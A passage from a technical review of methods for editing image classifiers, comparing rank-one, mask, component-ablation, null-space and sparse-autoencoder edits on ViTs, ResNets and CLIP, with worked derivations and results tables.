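The synthetic images were harder. For oil paintings, the learned mask's generalization was roughly 60% to 78%, and its locality was 74% to 84%. For stage lighting, generalization reached 95%, but locality was only about 65% to 80%.

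These generalization rates are difficult to interpret. Under the published formula, an edit on one oil painting counts as general if it corrects the other paintings in the group, most of which belong to different classes. An edit that corrects a painted stingray would then have to correct most painted wine bottles too. That would be a remarkable result, and evidence that the edit had adapted the network to the style itself. But the rates are so high that the evaluation may have compared only images of the same class. Yang and colleagues don't report the rates by class, so readers can't tell which images were compared.

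#### Why the rank-one edit may have struggled

Yang and colleagues attribute ROME's weak results to its design for GPT-style language models, but their choice of layer may also be part of the reason. They applied it to the last feed-forward layer. No attention layer follows to carry changes from the patches to the [CLS] token, so only the edit's effect on the [CLS] token itself matters. The edit therefore stores a new output for a single key, the 3,072 intermediate numbers of the [CLS] token. It helps with another volleyball photograph only to the extent that the photograph's key overlaps with the stored one, as measured by the factor s(k′) given earlier.

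Evidence from language models supports this explanation. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examined ROME in the language model GPT-J-6B and found that edits in higher layers carried over less well to rephrased prompts. Across 500 examples and layers 5 to 25, the key for the rephrased prompt also became less similar to the original key in the higher layers. The keys for two photographs of volleyballs might diverge in the same way inside a ViT, but the comparison tested ROME at only one depth. ROME's poor result is therefore weak evidence against rank-one edits in layers 8 to 10. It is also weak evidence about the simplified rank-one edit that Flovik tested on ResNet-18, which leaves out the statistics of other keys.

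#### The other borrowed methods

KE and MEND also edited later layers than the search indicated, and their training may have prepared them poorly for the task. Their hypernetworks were trained on ImageNet images, with a target label picked at random from the classes to which the ViT assigned the highest probabilities. Most of those training edits must have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. The CutMix training is closer to the real task because it restores a prediction that something in the image has disturbed.

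LoRA trains small matrices and adds their product, which has a rank of at most eight, to the original weights. Yang and colleagues credit the low rank for LoRA's good locality. This fits the layer search, in which unrestricted fine-tuning of attention layers hurt locality, and Brown and colleagues' finding that low rank by itself accounts for part of the rank-one edit's success. In this comparison, however, LoRA also generalized poorly.

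### How much the learned mask contributes

Yang and colleagues tested whether the learned mask does well simply because it changes few weights by replacing it with random masks of the same size. The random masks performed about as well as fine-tuning with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes small weight changes to exactly zero. The ℓ1 penalty generally beat the ℓ2 penalty. Random masking became significantly worse than the learned mask only when an edit changed less than 1.65% of the model's parameters, which is a tenth of the weights in the three layers.

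For edits that change more weights than that, much of the benefit seems to come from sparsity alone. Someone who can accept a moderate loss of locality could choose the weights at random and skip the nine hours of training. The hypernetwork is worth training when an edit has to be very sparse.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether the masks are specific to the mistake. At the sparsest setting, each mask selects 5% of the available entries. They measured the overlap of two masks by intersection over union, the number of entries selected by both divided by the number selected by at least one. Masks overlapped substantially for images in the same group and much less for images in different groups. In a comparison of eight groups, the average overlaps ranged from about 0.20 to 0.55.

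Even the low end of that range is far above chance. Two random masks of this size would share 0.25% of all entries and together cover 9.75%, for an overlap of about 0.026. An overlap of 0.20 means that two masks of equal size share a third of their selected entries. So the hypernetwork picks some of the same weights for a jeep as for a candle, and others that depend on the mistake. The shared weights might be useful for almost any edit in these layers. A comparison with a single learned mask used for every image would show how much the image-specific part adds, but the ablations compare only with random masks and penalties.

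Editing improved further with two or three images from the same group. The method averages their masks before applying the threshold, and Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to more precise selection of weights. The extra images may also have helped by giving gradient descent more than one example to fit. Training on only one image with the averaged mask would separate the two effects.

### Single edits on two sizes of one architecture

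Every result above comes from a single correction to a fresh copy of the network. A photo app would receive many complaints, and the comparison does not test how ten or a hundred successive edits would interact. If the first edit made the network misclassify a tenth of the borderline images it had previously got right, other images would have become borderline by the second edit. Yang and colleagues leave batch editing to later work.

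They repeated the comparison on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, and reached similar conclusions. They had chosen the benchmark for the larger model's mistakes, so they had to filter it for the smaller one, which left 65% of the photographs and all the synthetic images. They did not test a convolutional network, so the preference for layers 8 to 10 has no direct counterpart in a ResNet.

The ten methods do not include a sparse-feature edit either, since SALVE appeared a year later. Adding one would require someone to choose which features to weaken or strengthen, because the benchmark supplies only a picture and its correct label. For the volleyball photograph, the editor would have to find the features that led the network to answer "basketball", then decide which of them the network can do without when it sees a real basketball.

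## Edits that remove components, and edits confined to a null space

An editor could stop a network from calling a volleyball a basketball by switching off the parts that produce the wrong answer. Finding those parts is hard because a large classifier has tens of thousands of them, and what each one contributes depends on which others are running. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), a method that estimates these contributions one image at a time.

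Each component is one filter in a convolutional network or one row of a weight matrix in a ViT-B/16, which gives 22,720 components for a ResNet-50 and 82,944 for the ViT. A row is much smaller than an attention head, which contains 192 of them. COAR measures how components affect the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit and is positive when the network is right.

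For a given image, Shah and colleagues switch off a random 5% of the components by setting their weights to zero, and record the margin. They repeat this 100,000 times for the ResNet-50 and 200,000 times for the ViT, with a new random selection each time. A linear regression then fits

margin ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ

where the sum runs over the components that are still on. The number wᵢ estimates how much component i helps the network to classify this image correctly. If wᵢ is negative, the component pushes towards a wrong answer.

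Adding up the effects of switching off components one at a time, though simpler, poorly predicts the effect of switching off many at once. Shah and colleagues tested this method and COAR by switching off new random sets of 5% of the ResNet-50's filters, about 1,136 at once. COAR's predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for the one-at-a-time estimates, which were the best of the four alternatives to COAR.

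A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the edits described below switch off far fewer filters than the random sets did. COAR is therefore most useful for choosing candidate filters, which an editor can then test by switching them off. It needs a lot of computation because each of the 100,000 trials is a full run of the network on the image, though Shah and colleagues got similar estimates with a half to a fifth as many trials.

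### Switching off a few components

To turn these estimates into an edit, Shah and colleagues take a set T of target images, whose classification should change, and a set R of reference images, whose classification should stay the same. They give each component the score

τᵢ = (μᵢ(T) − μᵢ(R)) / √(σᵢ²(T)/|T| + σᵢ²(R)/|R|)

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of wᵢ over a set, and |T| and |R| are the numbers of images. Switching off the components with the lowest scores should raise the margins on the target images, and switching off those with the highest scores should lower them. A component that helps equally with both sets scores zero, however strong its effect.

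This procedure can start from a single misclassified image. In one case, switching off three filters changed a ResNet-50's prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues then corrected each of the network's roughly 12,000 errors on ImageNet's validation set with a separate edit. The median edit lowered accuracy by at most 0.2%, which means up to 100 additional errors on the 50,000 validation images to correct one.

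Those errors are probably not spread evenly. After the "ballpoint pen" edit, the images whose margins changed most, in either direction, showed pen-like objects. Such changes don't show up in average accuracy because gains offset losses. Shah and colleagues' formal definition of a good edit is stricter because it averages the absolute change in margin over the reference images.

Removing components can also suppress a whole class. Switching off eight filters cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%, with no comparable drop in any other class. The edit also worked on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet pictures.

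Further edits removed misleading cues. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on it reached 87% accuracy overall but only 64% on its worst combination of bird and background. Switching off 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst combination to 83% without lowering the average. Another ResNet-50 used gender to predict whether a celebrity had blond hair. Switching off 26 filters raised accuracy on its worst group from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%.

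For the third edit, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half the airplane images used to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Switching off 25 filters raised it to 84%, and accuracy on images without the square changed by no more than 1%. They needed only ten images with and without the square to find the filters, but they had to know that the square was the problem.

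Only one of their editing experiments used a transformer. They chose 300 rows in a CLIP ViT-B/16 using 15 pairs of images with and without misleading words added by computer. Editing these rows raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on new images with such words, and from 54% to 86% on photographs of real written words. Accuracy on images without words held steady. The dataset has eight different words, so the result is broader than the earlier repair of CLIP's response to "iPod".

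Switching components off can remove a misleading cue, but it cannot add a feature the network never learned, and Shah and colleagues do not claim it is the best way to edit. Their regression also works when they scale a component's activations down instead of setting its weights to zero, so the regression could guide more gradual edits.

### Attention heads that cause mistakes

In a vision transformer, an editor can also remove a whole attention head. If aₕ is the vector of 64 numbers that head h computes for a token in a ViT-Base, the attention layer adds

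Σₕ Oₕaₕ

to that token's vector, where each Oₕ is a 768 × 64 matrix, plus a bias. Setting one Oₕ to zero removes that head permanently without changing what the other eleven heads in the layer compute.

*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes a ViT that performed badly on a picture of an overskirt. Pruning head 9 in the last layer sharply raised the probability of the correct class, because it cut the attention between the [CLS] token and the patches. On another picture, pruning the same head greatly lowered the probability of "sunglass", while pruning head 10 raised it. Permanently removing head 9 to correct the overskirt error would therefore probably make the network worse at recognising sunglasses.

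*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a method for finding a set of attention heads that harm CLIP's image representations. The method replaces those heads' attention weights while the model runs but leaves the stored weights unchanged, so in this report's terms it is steering, not a permanent edit.

Huang and colleagues first identify the heads most responsible for a wrong prediction, then remove the corresponding features to correct it. Removing features could also change predictions on unrelated images. To balance the correction against such changes, they learn a projection matrix that refines the image representations.

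In the simplest case, a projection removes one direction u, a vector of length 1, from a representation x:

Px = x − (uᵀx)u.

An image whose representation has no component along u keeps that representation. If P acts on the penultimate activation, an editor can build it into the classifier's last layer, because W(Px) = (WP)x. The edited model then runs as fast as the original. Learning the matrix lets an editor search for directions that matter for the mistake and little else.

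Across several real-world datasets and editing benchmarks, Huang and colleagues report better generalization and locality than earlier editing methods for ViTs.

### Whether locating a behaviour shows where to edit

Yang and colleagues edited feed-forward layers because fine-tuning attention layers damaged locality. Huang and colleagues edited attention because they found that attention influences a ViT's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do. These findings are compatible, because a part of the model can strongly influence predictions without being suitable for editing.

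A part's influence is how much removing or disturbing it changes the output. Its suitability for editing depends on whether changing its weights can correct the chosen images without affecting others. Suppose part A adds 5 to the "volleyball" logit on every image, while part B adds 1, but only on images of volleyballs. Removing A changes the logit for a volleyball photograph five times as much as removing B does. But if the photograph needs one more unit to get the right label, doubling B is the better edit because it affects only images of volleyballs. Scaling A by 1.2 also adds one unit, but it does so on every image, including pictures of dogs and birthday cakes.

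The same distinction applies to fine-tuning. After one small step of gradient descent on image x, a logit g for another image x′ changes by about

−η ∇g(x′) · ∇ℓ(x)

where η is the step size, ℓ is the loss, and both gradients are taken over the weights being trained. Locality therefore depends on how much the gradients for unrelated images overlap. A layer can have a strong influence on every prediction and still have either a large or a small overlap.

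Attention layers may have more overlap because they use the same weights to compare tokens in every image. In a feed-forward layer, many of the 3,072 intermediate numbers may be close to zero for a given image, so their outgoing weights hardly affect the layer's output for that image. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference, because three attention layers of a ViT-B/16 contain about 7.1 million weights, half as many as three feed-forward layers.

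Yang and colleagues trained all the weights in three neighbouring attention layers, whereas Huang and colleagues removed features from selected attention heads. Training all of a layer's weights may damage it even if it can tolerate the targeted removal of features.

According to Shah and colleagues, an earlier paper on language models, *Does localization inform editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), showed that finding where a model stores a factual association does not necessarily help with editing it. Shah and colleagues consider the question contested and count their own results as evidence that locating a behaviour can help.

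I think both results make sense because COAR estimates the effect of switching a component off, which is what the edit then does. Its score also compares target images with reference images, so it selects components whose effects are specific to the targets and not just strong. Locating a behaviour with one kind of intervention and editing it with another does not ensure that the estimated effect will match the edit's effect. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues' method for choosing a layer in a ResNet-18 also fits this explanation, since it estimates how much a rank-one edit could achieve at each layer before making one.

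Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted causal tracing from work on language models to choose which layers to edit in *X-Edit*, a method for medical ViTs. They add noise to an image's patch tokens, restore the original feed-forward activation in one layer at a time, and measure how far the probability of the correct label recovers. They then edit the model by changing the weights of the three layers with the largest recovery.

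The network misclassifies these images even without noise. Causal tracing therefore finds layers that support the correct label, which may not be the layers that cause the mistake. Liu and colleagues found that editing more layers corrected more errors but reduced test accuracy further. They did not compare the traced layers with layers chosen another way, so it is unclear how much tracing contributes.

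### Weight changes that leave chosen inputs alone

X-Edit protects other predictions by restricting the weight change itself. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, had used the same restriction to edit facts in language models. The editor selects anchors, which are training images that the network already classifies correctly, and collects their keys at the layer to be edited. If these keys are the columns of a matrix K, the layer's outputs for them stay the same when

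(W + Δ)K = WK, or ΔK = 0.

This means that every row of Δ must be orthogonal to every anchor key. To construct such a change, Liu and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

0 = uᵀKKᵀu = ‖Kᵀu‖²

and therefore Kᵀu = 0, so u is orthogonal to every anchor key. Put all such eigenvectors, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others, into the columns of a matrix U₀, and let P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Then PK = U₀(U₀ᵀK) = 0. For any matrix M, the change Δ = MP satisfies ΔK = MPK = 0, so the editor can choose M freely to correct the error.

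The editor needs only KKᵀ for this, not the anchor images, so a hospital could compute the matrix once and correct later mistakes without access to the original patient scans.

Liu and colleagues then choose M by least squares. They want the layer to give new outputs for the misclassified images, and they add penalties for large weight changes and for disturbing earlier corrections. They find the new outputs with five steps of gradient-based optimization, so only the weight change that produces them has a closed formula. For a single error with key k, current output Wk and desired output v*, and with no earlier corrections, the formula reduces to

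Δ = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²).

This is another rank-one edit. Its formula is the one from Bau and colleagues with P in place of C⁻¹ and an extra 1 in the denominator, which comes from the penalty on large changes. Their version penalizes changes along common directions, while the null-space version allows no change along directions that the anchors use.

#### Inputs outside the anchors' span

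The constraint ΔK = 0 protects every linear combination of the anchor keys, because Δ(Kc) = (ΔK)c = 0 for any vector c. Any other key k′ has a part inside this span and a part orthogonal to it, Pk′. The edit has no effect on the first part, so Δk′ = ΔPk′, and the constraint doesn't limit the size of this change. The constraint can't rule out such changes altogether, because the edit works only if the misclassified image's own key also has a part outside the span.

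Suppose that keys have three coordinates and the anchors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The misclassified image has the key (1, 1, 0.1), which is nearly the sum of the anchors. The edit can change its output only through the small third coordinate. If the edit makes the full intended change, an unrelated image with the key (1, 1, 1) receives ten times that change. With the penalty on large changes, the misclassified image receives about 1% of the intended change and the unrelated image about 10%. The anchors' outputs stay the same in both cases, so checking them would not reveal these effects.

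Adding anchors protects more inputs but leaves fewer directions for the edit. The input to a feed-forward layer in ViT-Base has 768 dimensions, so the 500 anchors X-Edit uses by default leave at least 268. With 768 linearly independent anchors, P would be zero and the edit could not change the weights at all.

In practice, Liu and colleagues also allow changes along eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01. This gives the edit more directions to use, but ΔK is then only close to zero. Along each allowed direction, the squared components of the anchor keys sum to less than 0.01, so the anchors' outputs may change slightly.

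#### Patch tokens

Liu and colleagues take the anchor keys only from [CLS] tokens, which leaves a larger gap in the protection. The edited weights also process patch tokens, so an edit can change an anchor image's patch tokens while leaving its [CLS] token unchanged. If another block follows, attention can carry these changes to the [CLS] token and alter the prediction.

The condition ΔK = 0 preserves one layer's output for the tokens whose keys are columns of K. It preserves the predictions for the anchor images only if nothing else that reaches the [CLS] token changes. When an edit covers several layers, a change in an early layer can alter the keys that enter a later one, so that the later layer's matrix KKᵀ is out of date.

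### Results on medical images

Liu and colleagues tested X-Edit on four medical image collections and two versions of a liver fibrosis staging task. They compared it with methods including fine-tuning and Yang and colleagues' learned mask, but not with Huang and colleagues' attention-based method. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, with the number of errors corrected in brackets.

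| Task | Test images | Errors to correct | Fine-tuning with an ℓ2 penalty | Learned mask | X-Edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 14 | −0.94 (14) | −3.27 (12) | −0.36 (14) |
| Skin lesions | 2,005 | 93 | −4.04 (93) | −28.38 (77) | −1.00 (92) |
| Abdominal organs | 17,778 | 3 | −0.03 (3) | +0.06 (3) | +0.23 (3) |
| Retinas | 400 | 38 | −3.50 (38) | −9.25 (27) | −0.50 (38) |
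| Liver fibrosis, stages 1–3 against 4 | 141 | 11 | −29.79 (11) | −33.33 (6) | −5.68 (11) |
| Liver fibrosis, stage 1 against 2–4 | 141 | 8 | −56.74 (8) | 0.00 (1) | −4.25 (8) |

X-Edit corrected all but one of the 167 errors and usually lost much less accuracy than the other two methods. The difference was clearest on the second liver task. Fine-tuning corrected all eight errors but left the network with less than 44% accuracy on the test images, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. X-Edit also corrected all eight, with a net loss of six correctly classified test images. These liver test sets are small, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

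The learned mask's poor results are consistent with its earlier success with single edits, because here each network received up to 93 corrections. The 28-point drop on skin lesions suggests that keeping each edit sparse does not protect a network from the effects of many edits. X-Edit explicitly penalizes disturbing earlier corrections, which may explain part of its advantage.

The experiment provides less evidence about generalization, because Liu and colleagues count corrections only on the images used for the edits. With X-Edit, test accuracy fell in five of the six tasks, so new errors outnumbered any similar errors that the edits fixed in the test set. In the sixth, the organ task, three corrections came with a net gain of about 41 correct answers among 17,778 test images.

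## Switching sparse features on and off while an image model runs

X-Edit and most of the methods before it change a network's stored weights. Sparse features also allow steering, which switches features on or off while the model runs and leaves the weights fixed. Researchers have mostly used steering to test features, for instance to find out whether a "blue feathers" feature helps a model recognise blue jays. The results also matter for permanent edits, because SALVE uses the same kind of feature to make them.

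### Encode, change one entry, decode

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a vision transformer. The editor encodes a token's activation x as a code z, decodes z to x̂, and stores the error e = x − x̂. The editor then changes one entry of the code from zₗ to zₗ′, decodes again to get x̂′, and adds the stored error to get x′ = x̂′ + e. The rest of the network runs on x′ instead of x, and the editor compares the resulting output with the original.

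Most of this cancels:

x′ = x + (x̂′ − x̂) = x + (zₗ′ − zₗ) D[:, l].

When the reconstruction error is added back, the edit steers the activation along one decoder column by an amount that depends on the token. Setting the entry to zero subtracts zₗ D[:, l], which is large for a patch of blue feathers and zero for a patch where the feature is inactive. Steering with a fixed vector would change both patches by the same amount.

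Without the error, the network receives x̂′ = x′ − e. This changes every token even if no feature is switched off, so any drop in accuracy combines the effect of switching off the feature with the effect of imperfect reconstruction. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) report the effect of reconstruction alone in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. Their autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and works on the output of layer 11 in a CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 64.82% when PatchSAE's reconstruction replaced the activations with all features left on. A footnote mentions adding something back after reconstruction, but it can't have been the full error, because that would have kept accuracy at exactly 68.25%.

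The alternative is to use the reconstruction on both sides of the comparison. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) does this with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Its baseline encodes and decodes the activations without suppressing anything, which separates the effect of a feature from the effect of reconstruction. This works for an experiment, but a classifier in everyday use would still run on a poor reconstruction of its activations for every image, so the reconstruction error has to be added back.

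### Birds without blue feathers, beaches without sand

Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16. A separate linear layer classifies photographs into 200 bird species from CLIP's final [CLS] vector, with 79.9% accuracy. The user marks part of an image, such as the patches covering a blue jay's wing, and can then see which features are most active there, along with other images that activate them strongly. For the wing, those images show blue feathers.

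Suppressing a feature for blue plumage changed the model's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing "red feathers" changed it from purple finch to field sparrow. Suppressing a feature for the black necklace on a Canada warbler's chest changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler.

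The new answers make sense, which is better evidence than a change of label alone. But these are individual examples, and Stevens and colleagues report no success rate. They also don't show the effect of suppressing an unrelated feature in the same photographs, so a reader can't tell how easily these predictions change in general.

The second set of edits concerns segmentation, in which a model labels every region of an image. The model is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text, and a linear layer assigns one of 151 classes to each of its 256 patches. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all the patches of a beach scene changed the sandy area's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged. With a "bed" feature suppressed, the model labelled the pillows as "pillow" and the bedspread as "table". Suppressing a feature for cars removed all the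 cars and a van from the segmentation of a street scene.

Stevens and colleagues take the unaffected regions as evidence that the features are close to independent, but the procedure itself may explain much of why those regions don't change. If suppression means setting an entry to zero, it doesn't directly change a patch where the "sand" feature was already zero. The edit can reach that patch from other patches only through attention in the last block. A stricter test would be to suppress a feature in patches that contain two concepts, such as a towel half covered with sand, and check whether the model still detects the towel.

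### What adaptation changes in CLIP

Lim and colleagues used sparse features to study what happens inside CLIP when someone adapts it to a new task. They first tested whether the features matter for classification. For each ImageNet class, they found the features that its training images activate most often and switched them off. Accuracy fell as they removed more of these features, while removing the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large. Choosing which features to remove requires knowing each image's correct class, so the procedure tests what information the features carry but could not serve as an edit.

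Lim and colleagues then compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few extra tokens for the image and text encoders. On pictures of flowers, MaPLe raised accuracy on the classes used for training from 56.3% to 88.1%, but the highly active features stayed almost the same. On average, 10.8 features per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only about one class in a hundred gained or lost such a feature. Most of the other ten datasets showed the same pattern, and Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly connects existing concepts to the right classes.

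EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, was the clearest exception. An average of 4.1 features per class became highly active, while 6.9 remained so. Satellite images probably differ more from CLIP's training images than pictures of flowers do.

PatchSAE learned its features from CLIP before adaptation, which could bias the comparison towards finding that the adapted model reuses them. A new direction created by adaptation might appear only in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues repeated the switching-off experiment with an autoencoder trained on the adapted model and report that the features transfer, but the counts above still come from the original dictionary.

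The flower result suggests that many mistakes arise after the network has already recognised the relevant concepts. If so, switching off a concept is the wrong repair, and changing how the last layer weighs it, as SALVE does, is more promising. Adding new connections is also risky. With MaPLe, accuracy on the EuroSAT classes left out of training fell from 62.4% to 55.8%.

### How many features can steer CLIP

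A feature that changes the model's output for one blue jay image might do nothing useful for other images. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many features have a strong and narrow effect. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32, which has larger patches.

To test a feature, they set its activation to 150 on all patches, beyond which nothing more changed. They recorded how CLIP distributed its probability over a vocabulary of 5,000 words before and after. The steerability of feature f is in essence

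S_f = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ (P̃ᵢ(v) − Pᵢ(v))²

where N is the number of images, and Pᵢ(v) and P̃ᵢ(v) are the probabilities of word v for image i before and after steering. If the probability was thinly spread at first and steering moves it all onto n words in equal parts, the score is about 1/n. Joseph and colleagues count a feature as steerable above 0.10, which corresponds to ten such words or fewer.

A sample of 12,000 features from layer 11 included 1,322 (11%) that passed. About 100 of those moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Many others had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words. Some features may have failed because the vocabulary lacked a word for their concept. Joseph and colleagues suspect this of one feature that promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" together, with none dominating.

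Individual neurons were steerable about as often as features. The autoencoder's advantage is that it has 64 times as many units. In a sample of a quarter of the units in layer 11, features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons to about 50. The average neuron therefore reached more words than the average feature, but an editor who wants one particular concept is still much more likely to find it among the features.

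The score also doesn't measure whether the words fit the images that activate the feature. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still score well. So the 11% figure is not the share of features that promote words matching their images.

### Removing misleading cues

Joseph and colleagues then used their features to remove spurious cues. In one task, CLIP had to classify celebrities as male or female without relying on blond hair. In the other, based on the Waterbirds dataset, it had to tell water birds from land birds regardless of the background.

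They selected every feature whose average activation was higher, by at least a threshold τ, on images with the cue than on images without it. They set these features to zero in one layer at a time and chose τ on validation images. Under a strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy. They also tried a relaxed rule that prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

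| Accuracy on the worst group (%) | Celebrities | Waterbirds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | 77.78 | 22.43 |
| Sparse features off, strict rule | 81.11 | 24.61 |
| Sparse features off, relaxed rule | 86.67 | 36.60 |
| Neurons off, relaxed rule | 80.56 | 22.43 |
| Random sparse features off, relaxed rule | 78.89 | 22.59 |

Each row gives the best result across all layers and autoencoders. Overall accuracy also rose slightly in all four edits that used selected sparse features.

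The strict gains are small. The celebrity percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 images, which would mean that six more were classified correctly. The Waterbirds figures are consistent with a group of 642 images, with 14 more classified correctly. Joseph and colleagues also tried nearly 60 combinations of layer and autoencoder on the celebrity images, so the best result will partly reflect luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the relaxed results, because they are several times larger than any from the controls, which used random features or neurons.

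CLIP still misclassified nearly two thirds of the images in its worst Waterbirds group. Shah and colleagues, who removed filters, started with a network trained on Waterbirds that was already far more accurate on its worst group, so this result doesn't show that the method works less well than theirs.

The third task was the typographic attack. Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet pictures, compared activations with and without the words, and selected features in the last layer. They also included features whose decoder columns pointed in similar directions, for a total of 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Switching these off raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points.

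The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, but the method alone beat the earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, on only one of the three sets, by one point. Defense-Prefix inserts a learned token before the class names in the text encoder. The two methods act on different encoders, so one can use both, and together they reached 88% on the third set, better than either alone.

### Missing, split and shared features

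All these edits need a feature, or a group of features, that matches the concept. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals of Model Editing?*, an informal blog post, describes a failed attempt to stop a pathology model from using a known confounder, a variable that influenced its predictions about patients for the wrong reasons. The variable was well defined in the real world, but no feature in the autoencoder correlated with it. Blocking other unwanted features lowered the model's overall performance. The post gives no numbers and doesn't name the confounder, so it is an anecdote about one model, though the mechanism behind the failure is easy to reproduce with a theoretical example.

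Suppose that a concept adds a·u to an activation, where u has length 1 and nothing else in the activation lies along u. Suppose also that the dictionary contains u as a column. With the loss given earlier, the best code entry z minimises

(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0.

The solution is z = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and z = 0 otherwise. A concept that always contributes less than λ/2 never activates its feature, so keeping a column for it doesn't reduce the training loss. Its contribution ends up in the reconstruction error. The editor adds that error back, so no edit changes the concept, and the network can still use it. Even for a strong concept, setting its entry to zero leaves λ/2 of its contribution in place.

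A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty, but a weak concept may never be among the k largest entries it keeps. Joseph and colleagues' top-k autoencoders with 64 active features left between 17% and 32% of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained, depending on the layer, and a confounder could easily be part of that remainder.

A concept can also be split across several features, which makes it harder to remove. Sharma found separate features for fuselage windows on business jets and on airliners, and for the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and of the Dash 8. An editor who wants a classifier to ignore landing gear has to find every such feature, because the classifier can still use any that are left on. The 495 features used against typographic attacks may partly reflect the same problem. Joseph and colleagues' search for similar decoder columns is one way to find split features,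 but switching off the extra features risks side effects because some of them may have other functions.

A single feature can also combine things an editor would like to keep separate. Sharma's feature for the 737's landing gear also responds to regions around the engine, and his feature for the fairings under the wing also responds to parts of the fuselage. Suppressing either feature removes the evidence from both parts it responds to. This kind of mixing may have affected the pathology model, though the blog post doesn't establish it.

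Sparse autoencoder features still separate concepts better than neurons do. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a clear improvement for models such as CLIP, using a benchmark based on a large user study, and finds that sparsity and dictionary size matter most. A larger dictionary may also split one concept across more features, so an editor could reduce mixing but increase splitting. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) treat sparse features only as candidates for concepts, because the features can split, mix or change between training runs. This matters for permanent edits as well.

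### Why activation does not predict effect

Changing a feature that is active on exactly the right images can still give the wrong result. The encoder determines when the feature is active, but the effect of changing it depends on its decoder column and on everything the network computes afterwards.

The simplest case is removing a feature just before the last linear layer. This moves the logits in the same direction for every image, as steering with a fixed vector does, and only the size of the change varies. But the direction may not match what the feature's name suggests. For example, a feature might be active on every church but have a decoder column that adds equally to all ten Imagenette logits. Removing it would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between logits.

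In earlier layers, even the direction can vary. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma-2-2B, a language model, using autoencoders on the output of its layer 12. They removed one feature in many different prompts and recorded the change Δᵢ in the logits for each prompt i. The average agreement over n prompts is

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ), summed over all pairs with i ≠ k.

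C is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the pushes are unrelated. Few features behaved like a single reusable direction in any of the three types of autoencoder that Hoang and colleagues tested.

The experiments compared features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, with features that support an operation on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. The effects of fact features more often stayed within a few directions, though usually more than one, while those of operation features mostly scattered. Copying features would be expected to scatter, because removing one should lower the logit of whichever word the model was about to copy.

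The scattered features did affect the model's answers. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. On examples that the model had originally answered correctly, switching off nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore be essential to a task without providing a fixed direction for an edit.

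It is unclear how far this applies to vision transformers, since Hoang and colleagues tested only a language model. Stevens and colleagues edited near the end of the network, where few later layers could change the edit's effect. Joseph and colleagues edited every layer and got their best Waterbirds result from a middle layer. They did not need the effect to have a constant direction, because they judged the edit by accuracy over a whole group. Someone who wants a feature to raise or lower a particular logit has more reason to edit close to the output.

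### Discovering concepts and acting on them

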